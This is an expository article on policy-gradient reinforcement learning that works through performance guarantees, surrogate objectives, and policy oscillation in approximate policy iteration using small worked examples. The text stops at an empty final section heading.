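# Performance guarantees and stability of policy-gradient updates in reinforcement learning

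## Policies, returns and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided only by numerical rewards. The policy is the rule the program uses to choose an action in each situation. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They try out the current policy, estimate how its expected total reward would change if its parameters moved slightly, and move the parameters in the direction that increases it. *Policy Optimization Algorithms in a Unified Framework* (Wu, 2025) lists robot locomotion, chatbot fine-tuning, the training of reasoning models and the control of nuclear fusion among the uses of policy optimisation.

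Each policy-gradient step relies on an estimate that holds only near the current policy. A step that is too large can make the policy worse, and a series of such steps can make its performance oscillate. A performance guarantee is a theorem about how much an update can improve or worsen performance, while stability concerns whether a sequence of updates settles down. Both matter most when training has to happen on the real machine because no reliable simulator exists. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) point out in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* that in this setting every policy used during training has to be safe, not only the final one.

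### A decision problem with five cells

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ for each possible next state $s'$. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

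In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) uses the example of a column of five cells with two actions, up and down. The top and bottom cells end the episode. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. We number the three inner cells 1, 2 and 3 from the top and assume that every episode starts in cell 2.

A policy $\pi$ gives a probability $\pi(a|s)$ to each action in each state. The return of a policy is its expected total reward,

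$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. One can read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction stops at any given step, so that $\gamma=0.99$ corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps. In the column of cells, $\gamma=0$ would make every move worthless except the last one out of cell 3. With $\gamma=1$ a detour through cell 1 would cost nothing. The numbers below use $\gamma=0.9$, at which the direct route from cell 2 earns 0.9, the most that any policy can get.

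Three further quantities describe how good a situation or a choice is. The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards under $\pi$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same thing when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ takes over afterwards. The advantage is the difference,

$$A_\pi(s,a)=Q_\pi(s,a)-V_\pi(s),$$

and it measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average choice in that state. Its average over the policy's own actions is therefore zero in every state, a trivial fact on which a good deal depends later.

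Last comes the visitation distribution, the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state:

$$d_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s\,|\,\pi).$$

For the policy that goes up or down with equal probability everywhere, the values work out as follows.

| Cell | $V_\pi$ | $Q_\pi$(down) | $Q_\pi$(up) | $A_\pi$(down) | $A_\pi$(up) | $d_\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
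| 1 | 0.170 | 0.340 | 0 | +0.170 | −0.170 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.603 | 0.153 | +0.225 | −0.225 | 0.168 |
| 3 | 0.670 | 1 | 0.340 | +0.330 | −0.330 | 0.076 |

The return is the value of the starting cell, 0.378. The three visitation figures add up to only 0.32 because the rest of the discounted time falls after the episode ends. These figures also depend on the policy. A policy that always goes down never visits cell 1, so its $d_\pi$ is 0 there.

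### The policy gradient theorem

Improving a policy in small steps requires one that can change gradually. Jamieson's reason for using action probabilities, given in lecture slides for a 2026 course on statistical reinforcement learning, is that a policy that picks one fixed action per state is not differentiable in its parameters. For a finite set of actions, the usual choice is the softmax, $\pi_\theta(a|s)\propto\exp(f_\theta(s,a))$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $f_\theta$ may be a lookup table or a neural network.

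There is a stability argument here too. The older approach learns action values and then always takes the action with the highest estimate, so an arbitrarily small change in an estimate can flip the choice. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, contrast this with a directly parameterised policy, where a small change in $\theta$ makes only a small change in the policy and in the states it visits. They then prove the central result of the field, the policy gradient theorem:

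$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q_\pi(s,a).$$

Here $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ under $\pi$, $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the gradient of that action's probability with respect to the parameters, and $d_\pi(s)$ is the weight on state $s$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ converts these weights from shares of time to discounted numbers of visits.

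We can check this on the five cells. Let the policy go down with the same probability $p$ in every cell. Raising $p$ moves probability from "up" to "down", so each cell contributes $d_\pi(s)\,[Q_\pi(s,\text{down})-Q_\pi(s,\text{up})]/(1-\gamma)$ to the slope. At $p=0.5$ the contributions are 0.257, 0.756 and 0.499, and the slope is 1.513. This problem is small enough to solve exactly. The solution is $J(p)=0.9p^2/(1-1.62\,p(1-p))$, and its derivative at $p=0.5$ is also 1.513.

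Papers differ in how they scale the visitation measure and the values. Sutton and colleagues and Papini and colleagues leave the factor $1-\gamma$ out of the visitation measure, which then sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and their gradient formula has no factor in front. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) normalises both the distribution and the values, but its printed gradient formula lacks a factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ that these conventions require (the factor appears in the next result). At $\gamma=0.99$, such an error changes the step by a factor of 100.

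### Why the visitation distribution has no derivative in the formula

The policy gradient theorem gives the exact gradient by differentiating only the action probabilities, even though changing the policy also changes which states it reaches.

The proof by Sutton and colleagues shows why the policy gradient needs no derivative of the state distribution. Applying the product rule to the value of a state, $V_\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)Q_\pi(s,a)$, gives two terms. The first, $\sum_a\nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q_\pi(s,a)$, is local to $s$. The second contains $\nabla Q_\pi(s,a)$, which equals $\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\nabla V_\pi(s')$, the discounted gradient at the next state, because rewards and transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$. Repeatedly substituting the same expression for that gradient leaves a sum of local terms over all the states the policy may reach, each weighted by the discounted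 probability of reaching that state. These weights are the visitation distribution. $Q_\pi$ already includes the benefit of moving towards better states, because it counts all the discounted rewards that follow an action.

The course notes *Policy Gradient Theorem* give a different derivation that is more useful for what comes later. It expands the return after a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$ in terms of advantages. The parameter change alters both the policy's action probabilities and how often it visits each state. The change in visits alone contributes nothing, because it multiplies the average advantage under the current policy, which is zero. To first order, only the change in action probabilities matters, evaluated at the old visitation frequencies. The change in visits also multiplies the change in action probabilities, but this product is second order in $\Delta\theta$ and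 therefore negligible for an infinitesimal step.

Policy updates take finite steps. The theorem gives the exact slope of $J$ at the current policy, but it doesn't show how far from that policy the slope remains a good approximation. The surrogate objective, which estimates the new policy's return using the old visitation distribution, has the same limitation. It matches $J$ in value and slope at the current policy but may differ from it elsewhere.

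### REINFORCE, baselines and critics

The sum over all states is out of reach in any realistic problem, so practice relies on sampling. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient is an average over states and actions that the policy produces by itself when it runs. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest estimator of this kind. With $N$ episodes of length $T$,

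$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^i|s_t^i)\Big)\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t^i-b\Big),$$

where $b$ is a constant, the baseline. The training loop is short: collect $N$ episodes with the current policy, compute $\hat g$, set $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\hat g$ with step size $\alpha$, discard the data, repeat. It needs no model of the environment. The University of Washington's *policy gradients* notes explain why: the log-probability of an episode is a sum of terms for the starting state, the transitions and the policy, and only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$.

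REINFORCE's gradient estimates can have high variance. In a single decision between two actions with rewards of 101 and 100, each chosen with probability one half, the true gradient with respect to the probability $p$ of the better action is 1. Without a baseline, each sample gives either $101/0.5=202$ or $-100/0.5=-200$. The expected value is correct, but an average over a few dozen samples has the wrong sign nearly half the time. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 from the rewards changes the samples to $0.5/0.5$ and $-(-0.5)/0.5$, which both equal 1.

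Subtracting $b$ does not change the expected value of the gradient estimate, because action probabilities sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero. The baseline can depend on the state but not on the action. The usual choice is an estimate of $V_\pi(s)$, so that the gradient of the log-probability is multiplied by an estimate of the advantage. The estimator can also drop the rewards that came before an action from that action's term, since the action cannot influence them. This can reduce variance further without adding bias.

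Actor-critic methods learn a value estimate $\hat V$ (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor). Instead of waiting for the rest of the episode, they use $r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$ to estimate the advantage of action $a_t$. This greatly reduces variance but introduces bias, because a wrong critic gives a wrong gradient however many samples one collects. Generalised advantage estimation, which Murphy describes, averages estimates that use one, two or more steps of rewards before relying on the critic, with a parameter $\lambda$ that trades bias against variance. Sutton and colleagues found that a learned critic leaves the gradient exact if it minimises its squared error under the current policy and its gradient with respect to its own parameters matches $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. The second condition is restrictive, and they report a remark by John Tsitsiklis that only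 critics linear in the components of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ may satisfy it.

### How far apart two policies are

The size of a step in $\theta$ is a poor guide to how much the policy has changed, because the same parameter change can alter one policy a lot and another hardly at all. Most guarantees measure the change between the action distributions instead. In a given state, the total variation (TV) distance between an old policy $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$ is

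$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi')=\tfrac12\sum_a|\pi(a|s)-\pi'(a|s)|,$$

which is the largest difference in probability that the two policies can give to any set of actions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi'(a|s)}.$$

Total variation distance (TV) is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1, while Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence has no upper limit and depends on the order of its arguments. Bounding KL also bounds TV, by Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}^2\le\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}$.

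In the five-cell task, the old policy goes down with probability 0.5. The table compares it with three new policies. The last two columns show the return predicted from the slope of 1.513 and the true return.

| Probability of "down" under $\pi'$ | TV | KL($\pi$‖$\pi'$) | KL($\pi'$‖$\pi$) | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.529 | 0.530 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.511 | 0.368 | 0.983 | 0.853 |
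| 1.0 | 0.50 | infinite | 0.693 | 1.134 | 0.900 |

For the small step, the prediction is nearly perfect and the order of the arguments in the KL divergence makes no visible difference. For the largest step, extrapolating from the slope predicts a higher return than any policy can achieve. Larger steps still improve the return in this task, but the formula does not guarantee this.

Both measures compare distributions in one state. Comparing whole policies requires combining the values across states, usually by averaging under $d_\pi$ or taking the maximum over all states. The maximum is more cautious, but a single state that the policy almost never visits can determine it.

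### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy when they come from the policy being evaluated or improved, and off-policy when they come from another source, such as an earlier version of that policy or a human operator's log. The value-learning algorithms SARSA and Q-learning illustrate the difference. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, SARSA updates its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ using the action that the current policy takes in $s'$, so it learns the values of that policy. Q-learning uses the action in $s'$ with the highest estimated value, regardless of which action comes next, so it can learn from off-policy data.

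The policy gradient is an average over $d_\pi$ and $\pi$, so REINFORCE needs on-policy data, and strictly speaking every batch is out of date after one update. Collecting a new batch each time requires many more samples, so methods such as TRPO and PPO reuse data from the old policy. They weight it by the probability ratio $\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$, which corrects for the change in action probabilities but not for the change in the state distribution. Correcting for both requires multiplying the ratios along the episode, and the product can become very large. A ratio of 1.2 at each of fifty steps gives a product of about 9,100, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate.

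### Three questions from 2002

Kakade and Langford put three questions to any method that improves a policy step by step:

1. Is there a performance measure that is sure to improve at every step?
2. How hard is it to verify that a particular update improves this measure?
3. What level of performance does the method reach after a reasonable number of updates?

They deliberately did not ask how good the policy becomes in the limit, since nobody can wait for the limit.

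Policy gradient methods guarantee improvement when the gradient is exact and the step is small enough, because gradient ascent then increases $J$ itself. In practice, a practitioner can't be certain that either condition holds.

In one example, the states form a chain with the goal at the right-hand end, and two of the three actions lead left while one leads right. With 50 states, a policy that chooses at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal from the far end. Until it gets there, every reward is zero, and so is any sensible estimate of the gradient. That estimate is quite accurate in absolute terms, because the true gradient is tiny, but it gives no information about direction, which is all an update needs.

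As far as Kakade and Langford knew in 2002, nobody had analysed how good a policy would be after a reasonable time of gradient ascent. They built an example with two states, $i$ and $j$, and a softmax policy that initially spends 80% of its time in $i$ and 20% in $j$. Improving the choice in $i$ means staying there more often, which reduces visits to $j$ and slows learning there. The share of time in $j$ falls as low as $10^{-7}$, and the average reward reaches a long plateau. They computed this curve for an infinitesimally small learning rate, so neither sampling noise nor an oversized step causes the plateau. A method can therefore improve at every step and still make almost no progress.

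## Why an update can lower the return, and why returns oscillate

For the largest step in the five-cell task, extrapolating from the slope gave a predicted return of 1.134, although no policy can earn more than 0.9. An exact formula for the difference between two policies' returns explains the excess.

### The performance difference identity

Kakade and Langford proved that for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

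$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_{\pi'}(s)\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

The gain from switching to $\pi'$ is the old policy's advantage averaged over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. The formula is exact, however different the two policies are.

The proof follows one run of $\pi'$ and scores it with the old policy's values. The advantage $A_\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1})-V_\pi(s_t)$. Adding these terms up along the run, with discounting, gives

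$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1})-V_\pi(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t-V_\pi(s_0),$$

because every value except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The average of the right-hand side over many runs of $\pi'$ is $J(\pi')-J(\pi)$, since both policies start from the same distribution of states.

In the five cells, let $\pi$ go up or down with equal probability and let $\pi'$ always go down. $\pi'$ passes through cell 2 and then cell 3, where the advantages of "down" are 0.225 and 0.330. The gain is $0.225+0.9\times0.330=0.522$, and adding the old return of 0.378 gives the new return of 0.900. The advantage in cell 1 does not affect the gain, because $\pi'$ never goes there.

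### The surrogate objective

The difficulty with the identity is $d_{\pi'}$. The data come from $\pi$, and finding the best $\pi'$ this way would require the visitation distribution of every candidate. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, replace it with the distribution of the old policy. The result is the surrogate objective:

$$L_\pi(\pi')=J(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

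In the five-cell example, the old policy makes 0.76, 1.68 and 0.76 discounted visits to cells 1, 2 and 3. Weighting by these visits gives a surrogate value of 1.134 for the policy that always goes down. This equals the value extrapolated from the slope because the action probabilities are linear in $p$. It exceeds the policy's actual return of 0.9 because the surrogate counts improvements in cells that the new policy visits less often or not at all.

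Subtracting the identity from the surrogate gives the error:

$$L_\pi(\pi')-J(\pi')=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big[d_\pi(s)-d_{\pi'}(s)\big]\sum_a\big[\pi'(a|s)-\pi(a|s)\big]A_\pi(s,a).$$

Including $-\pi(a|s)$ in the last bracket does not change the sum, because the old policy's average advantage is zero in every state. Each term now multiplies a change in visits by a change in action probabilities. Both changes are zero at $\pi'=\pi$, so the surrogate and the return have the same value there. They also have the same gradient, because the derivative of a product is zero where both factors are zero. The two curves may cross elsewhere, as they do in the five cells somewhere between $p=0.6$ and $p=0.9$, but they have to agree in both value and gradient only at $\pi$.

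A sufficiently small step that raises $L_\pi$ therefore also raises $J$, but Schulman and colleagues point out that this does not establish how large the step can be. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) states that the old policy's advantages are a good guide to the new policy's return only when both policies visit the states with similar probabilities. The next section turns that condition into bounds.

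### Two states that look the same

The smallest example of a harmful update needs two states, *front* and *back*. Every episode starts in front, where action 1 leads to back and action 0 ends the episode with a reward of 0. In back, both actions end the episode; action 0 gives a reward of 1 and action 1 gives 0. The program cannot distinguish the two states, so it has a single parameter $p$, the probability of action 1 in either state. Wagner uses the same task in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* and thinks it is probably the simplest in which greedy methods oscillate even with accurate sampling.

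To earn the reward, the program must take action 1 in front and then action 0 in back, so without discounting

$$J(p)=p(1-p).$$

The best value is $p=0.5$, with a return of 0.25. Since $\gamma=1$ here, expected visits per episode replace $d_\pi/(1-\gamma)$. The program visits front once per episode and back $p$ times on average.

Suppose the old policy has $p=0.1$, which gives a return of 0.09. Its values are 0.09 in front and 0.9 in back. The last column of the table shows the average advantage, under the old policy's values, of a new policy that takes action 1 with probability $p'$.

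| State | Visits under the old policy | Advantage of action 1 | Advantage of action 0 | Expected advantage of $p'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 1 | +0.81 | −0.09 | $0.9\,(p'-0.1)$ |
| Back | 0.1 | −0.90 | +0.10 | $-(p'-0.1)$ |

Raising $p$ helps in front and hurts in back. The surrogate multiplies the harm by 0.1, the old policy's visits to back:

$$L(p')=0.09+0.9(p'-0.1)-0.1(p'-0.1)=0.01+0.8p'.$$

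The identity multiplies it by $p'$, the new policy's visits:

$$J(p')=0.09+0.9(p'-0.1)-p'(p'-0.1)=p'(1-p').$$

The difference is exactly $(p'-0.1)^2$. One factor of $p'-0.1$ is the increase in visits to back, and the other is the loss on each visit.

| New $p'$ | Surrogate | True return | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
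| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.0475 | 0.7225 |
| 1.00 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

At $p'=0.95$ the surrogate predicts a return of 0.77, more than eight times the starting return, while the true return falls to 0.0475, about half its starting value. Maximising the surrogate without a limit leads to $p'=1$, where the program always reaches the back state and never collects the reward. More data would not help, because every number in the table is exact.

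A step from $p=0.1$ raises the return as long as $p'$ stays below 0.9. In general, a step of length $\Delta$ from $p$ changes the return by $(1-2p)\Delta-\Delta^2$. The first term is the surrogate's prediction, and the second is the loss from the shift in visits. Near $p=0.5$ the slope $1-2p$ is close to zero, so even a short step can lower the return.

### Exact gradient steps that never settle

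The slope of $J$ is $1-2p$, so a gradient step of size 1 moves $p$ to $p+(1-2p)=1-p$. If $p$ starts at 0.1, it jumps to 0.9, then back to 0.1, and so on forever.

| Updates made | $p$ | Visits to back | Slope from front | Slope from back | Total slope | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | 0.09 |

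At $p=0.1$ the program would nearly always choose correctly in the back state, but it reaches that state in only one episode out of ten. The back state therefore has a weight of only 0.1 in the gradient, so the front state dominates and the update raises $p$. After the update, the program reaches the back state in nine episodes out of ten and usually chooses wrongly there. The back state's weight is now 0.9, and action 1 in the front state has lost most of its value because it leads to a state where the program does badly, so the next update undoes the first by lowering $p$.

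With step size $\alpha$, each update multiplies the distance from 0.5 by $1-2\alpha$. A step size of 0.5 reaches the optimum in one update. Between 0.5 and 1, $p$ crosses 0.5 on every update but lands closer to it each time, and above 1 the swings grow. With $\alpha=1.1$ and $p$ confined to the range from 0 to 1, $p$ moves from 0.1 to 0.98, then to 0, and then alternates between 1 and 0, where the return is zero.

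These thresholds depend on how the policy's parameter determines the probability $p$. If a softmax produces $p$ from a single score $\theta$, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the same change in the parameter moves $p$ much less, and the optimum remains stable for step sizes up to 16.

In the table the return is 0.09 after every update, so a plot of return against training time would show a flat line, just like a run that has converged at a poor level. But the action probabilities are still changing, with a total variation distance of 0.8 between successive policies. Policy oscillation here means repeated movement between policies, whether or not the return changes. *Cautious Policy Programming* (Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara, 2021) instead uses the term for updated policies that do worse than earlier ones, and by that definition this run does not oscillate.

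### When an update cannot do harm

If the new policy's expected advantage, $\sum_a\pi'(a|s)A_\pi(s,a)$, is at least zero in every state, then so is every term in the performance difference identity, whatever the state weights $d_{\pi'}$. The return therefore cannot fall, however large the step. Schulman and colleagues use this to derive the classic guarantee for policy iteration, a method that switches in every state to the action with the highest value under the current policy.

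The guarantee also covers exact gradient steps when each state has its own parameters. If the policy is a softmax with one score for each state and action, the gradient for a score is a non-negative multiple of $\pi(a|s)A_\pi(s,a)$. In states the policy visits, a step therefore multiplies the probability of each action by a factor above 1 if its advantage is positive and below 1 if it is negative, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In states it never visits, the probabilities don't change. The advantages in each state average to zero under the old policy, so their average under the new policy cannot be negative, whatever the step size.

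Suppose the program in the two-state task could distinguish front from back and had a separate probability for each. The return would be $p_{\text{front}}(1-p_{\text{back}})$. When both probabilities are 0.1, the slopes are $+0.9$ and $-0.1$, so a gradient step of size 1 gives $p_{\text{front}}=1$ and $p_{\text{back}}=0$, which raises the return from 0.09 to 1. With the shared parameter and the same step size, the return never exceeds 0.09.

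An update can therefore lower the return only if it makes the expected advantage negative in some state that the new policy visits. Even then, the return may not fall. For example, moving $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the choice in back worse but still raises the return. A negative expected advantage can arise from approximate values, estimation errors or shared parameters. Every neural network policy has shared parameters, since the same weights determine its behaviour in all states. According to Schulman and colleagues, a method that relies on estimates typically cannot avoid a negative expected advantage in some states.

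*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which sampling error and a shared representation combine. From the starting state, the program reaches state $s_2$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and state $s_3$ with probability $\epsilon$, and its neural network represents both states identically. Action $a_2$ gives a reward of 2 in $s_2$ but $-2/\epsilon$ in $s_3$. The current policy rarely tries $a_2$, so the data rarely or never include the large loss. If $\epsilon=0.1$ and the policy tries $a_2$ once in a hundred times, a thousand episodes will include the reward of 2 about nine times and the loss of 20 about once, so a batch of a hundred episodes will usually contain no loss. If the program then switches to always choosing $a_2$, its average reward from this choice is $0.9\times2-0.1\times20=-0.2$.

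The policy has no influence on which of the two states it reaches, so the update does not change how often it visits each one. With exact averages, the gradient would have pointed away from $a_2$, but the current policy produced too little data about the one case that mattered. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains that, in general, simulating a policy to evaluate it yields few samples from states the policy seldom visits, and that the resulting errors can seriously distort the next policy.

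### A plateau without any harmful step

Policy-gradient updates that never lower the return can still leave it almost unchanged for a long time. In Kakade and Langford's two-state plateau example, the policy has a separate score for each state-action pair, so the return never falls with exact gradients and infinitesimal steps. Yet the average reward stays flat at about 1 for a period that they plot on a scale of $10^7$ time units.

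The cause is the factor $d_\pi(s)$ in the gradient. As the share of time spent in the neglected state $j$ falls from 0.2 to about one in ten million, learning there slows by a factor of two million for the same action values. A program that learns from samples would visit $j$ about once in ten million steps.

In the front-and-back task, visits to the neglected state rose sharply after each update, and the policy overshot. In this task, visits to the neglected state dwindle, and smaller steps would only make the wait longer.

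Kakade and Langford call the underlying problem a measure mismatch. The identity expresses the gap between the current policy and an optimal one as an average of advantages over the states that the *optimal* policy visits, whereas the gradient averages over the states that the *current* policy visits. A large advantage in $j$ can therefore account for most of the gap but barely affect the gradient, so a nearly zero gradient does not show that a policy is nearly optimal.

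Their remedy is to start episodes from a wider spread of states. If episodes start in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s)$, the visitation distribution gives $s$ a share of at least $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and half of all episodes starting in $j$, the share of $j$ is at least 0.005, fifty thousand times the share in their example. This requires a simulator, or a machine that an operator can put into any chosen state. The updates also now improve the return averaged over the wider set of starting states, which may not improve the return from the real starting distribution.

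### Oscillation and chattering in approximate policy iteration

Researchers knew about oscillating policies long before they trained large neural networks with policy gradients. Much of the theory concerns approximate policy iteration, which repeatedly estimates the action values of the current policy and then switches to the greedy policy, the one that takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. If the values are exact, each switch improves the policy until it is optimal, but Bertsekas describes how policies based on approximate values tend to start cycling after a few iterations.

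The front-and-back task shows how. The program now stores two numbers, $w_1$ and $w_0$, the average reward that followed each action in the past. It takes the action with the higher number 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time, so $p$ is always either 0.9 or 0.1. Averaging over visits to both states gives

$$w_1=\frac{1-p}{1+p},\qquad w_0=\frac{p}{1+p}.$$

At $p=0.1$ the estimates are 0.82 for action 1 and 0.09 for action 0, so the program switches to action 1. At $p=0.9$ the estimates are 0.05 for action 1 and 0.47 for action 0, so it switches back. $p$ therefore alternates endlessly between 0.1 and 0.9, as it does under gradient steps of size 1.

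The standard explanation divides the space of value parameters into regions, one for each greedy policy. Bertsekas calls this division the greedy partition. The example has two regions, $w_1>w_0$ and $w_1<w_0$. Evaluating a policy produces a point in this space, and the region containing that point determines the next policy. If a policy's point lies in that policy's own region, the method has converged. In the example, each policy's point lies in the other policy's region. There are finitely many greedy policies, and each determines its successor, so the sequence must return to an earlier policy and then cycle (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, 2015). A problem may have many cycles, and the starting point determines which one the method enters.

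Chattering is a less obvious form of the same problem. Many programs use optimistic policy iteration, which moves the estimates a small part of the way towards the latest evaluation and then chooses a new policy, rather than waiting for a full evaluation. Suppose each update in the example moves $w_1$ and $w_0$ by a small fraction $\kappa$ of the distance to their new values. When $w_1$ is higher, the program mostly takes action 1, and the evaluation lowers $w_1$ and raises $w_0$. The reverse happens when $w_0$ is higher. As $\kappa$ shrinks, both estimates settle at 1/3, on the boundary between the regions, so a log of the value parameters would show convergence. But the policy keeps switching, with about 63% of the updates at $p=0.9$ and the rest at $p=0.1$, and it switches just as often however small $\kappa$ is.

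The policies in a cycle may be poor, and Bertsekas notes that there is often no way to tell how far they are from optimal. The guarantees are much weaker than for a method that converges. If each evaluation is accurate to within $\delta$ in every state, approximate policy iteration eventually produces policies within $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$ of optimal. If it converges to a single policy, that policy is within $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal. At $\gamma=0.99$, these bounds are $19{,}800\delta$ and $198\delta$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so for $\delta=0.01$ the first bound, 198, is worthless, while the second, about 2, is quite informative. Bertsekas adds that results in experiments are often better than either bound suggests.

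He also describes aggregation, a method that makes the policies converge. It merges similar states into groups, with fixed weights for the states inside each group, and solves the resulting smaller problem. Because the weights do not change with the policy, the smaller problem is an ordinary decision problem, and policy iteration on it converges. In the front-and-back task, though, it can converge to a policy that earns nothing. With weights of one half each, for example, action 0 is worth 0.5 and action 1 is worth half the group's value, so the method settles on always taking action 0 and never leaves the front state.

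### Oscillation as overshooting

Wagner treats the greedy switch as an extremely long gradient step to explain why greedy methods fall into cycles while gradient methods, with suitable step sizes, converge. The greedy partition describes the cycles but does not explain this difference.

The relevant step is the natural gradient, which corrects the ordinary gradient for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For a softmax policy whose score for each action is a weighted sum of features, and a critic built on the same features, the natural gradient equals the critic's weights. In the front-and-back task, it is the difference between the two action estimates:

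$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,(w_1-w_0)=\theta+\alpha\,\frac{1-2p}{1+p}.$$

When $\alpha$ is very large, the new term is much larger than the old value of $\theta$, so the policy puts nearly all its probability on the action with the higher estimate, as the greedy policy does. For this equivalence to hold over many updates, either the step sizes must grow rapidly or the size of $\theta$ must be capped, since otherwise earlier steps would still affect the policy.

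Whether such long steps are harmful depends on where the best policy lies. A softmax policy can approach a deterministic choice only by letting its parameters grow without limit. When the program can identify every state and has the exact values, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so the return keeps rising in the direction of the natural gradient and a long step cannot overshoot. When states look alike or the values are approximate, the best policy that the program can represent may be a random mixture, which has finite parameters. In the front-and-back task, this policy is $p=0.5$, or $\theta=0$. Natural gradient steps with $\alpha$ below 6 settle there if they start close by. Larger steps jump past it, and a greedy step, which is the limiting case, always does.

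Approximate values can also move the policy towards a reward that it cannot reach. Wagner describes a task in which the program estimates each value using its estimate for the next step, as actor-critic methods do, and treats states that look alike as the same state. The estimates then combine the first half of one path with the second half of another, so they include a reward that no sequence of actions can reach. When the policy moves towards this reward, the mix of visited states changes and the estimates no longer include it. The policy then moves back, the error returns, and the cycle repeats.

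The obvious cure is to soften the greedy choice, for example by using a softmax over the estimated values with a temperature $\tau$, where a higher temperature makes the choice more random. Wagner shows in *Optimistic policy iteration and natural actor-critic* that the temperature acts as an inverse step size: if each update moves the values by a fraction $\kappa$ towards the new evaluation, the effective step is $\kappa/\tau$. Softening the choice enough restores convergence, but the method converges where the policy's parameters equal its own value estimates divided by the temperature. At an optimal policy of the mixed kind, the gradient is zero, so the estimated differences between actions are also zero, and a softmax over equal values is the uniformly random policy. A soft-greedy method therefore cannot settle at such an optimum unless the optimum is uniformly random.

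The front-and-back task is this exception, because its best policy is $p=0.5$. It stops being one if the reward for action 0 in front is 0.2 instead of 0. The return then becomes $(1-p)(p+0.2)$, and the best policy is $p=0.4$, with a return of 0.36. With full updates ($\kappa=1$) and a temperature of 1, the soft-greedy method converges to $p=0.475$, where the return is nearly as good, at 0.354. At a temperature of 0.1, the fixed point is closer to the optimum, at $p=0.422$, but the method no longer settles there. Starting from $p=0.5$, it eventually alternates between a policy that almost always takes action 0 and one that almost always takes action 1, and the return swings between 0.20 and almost 0.

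Wagner stresses that the loss from softness may be negligible in a particular task, as it is here at a temperature of 1. His result shows that no temperature gives both convergence and exact optimality, but it does not make greedy methods useless.

### How gradient oscillation differs from greedy oscillation

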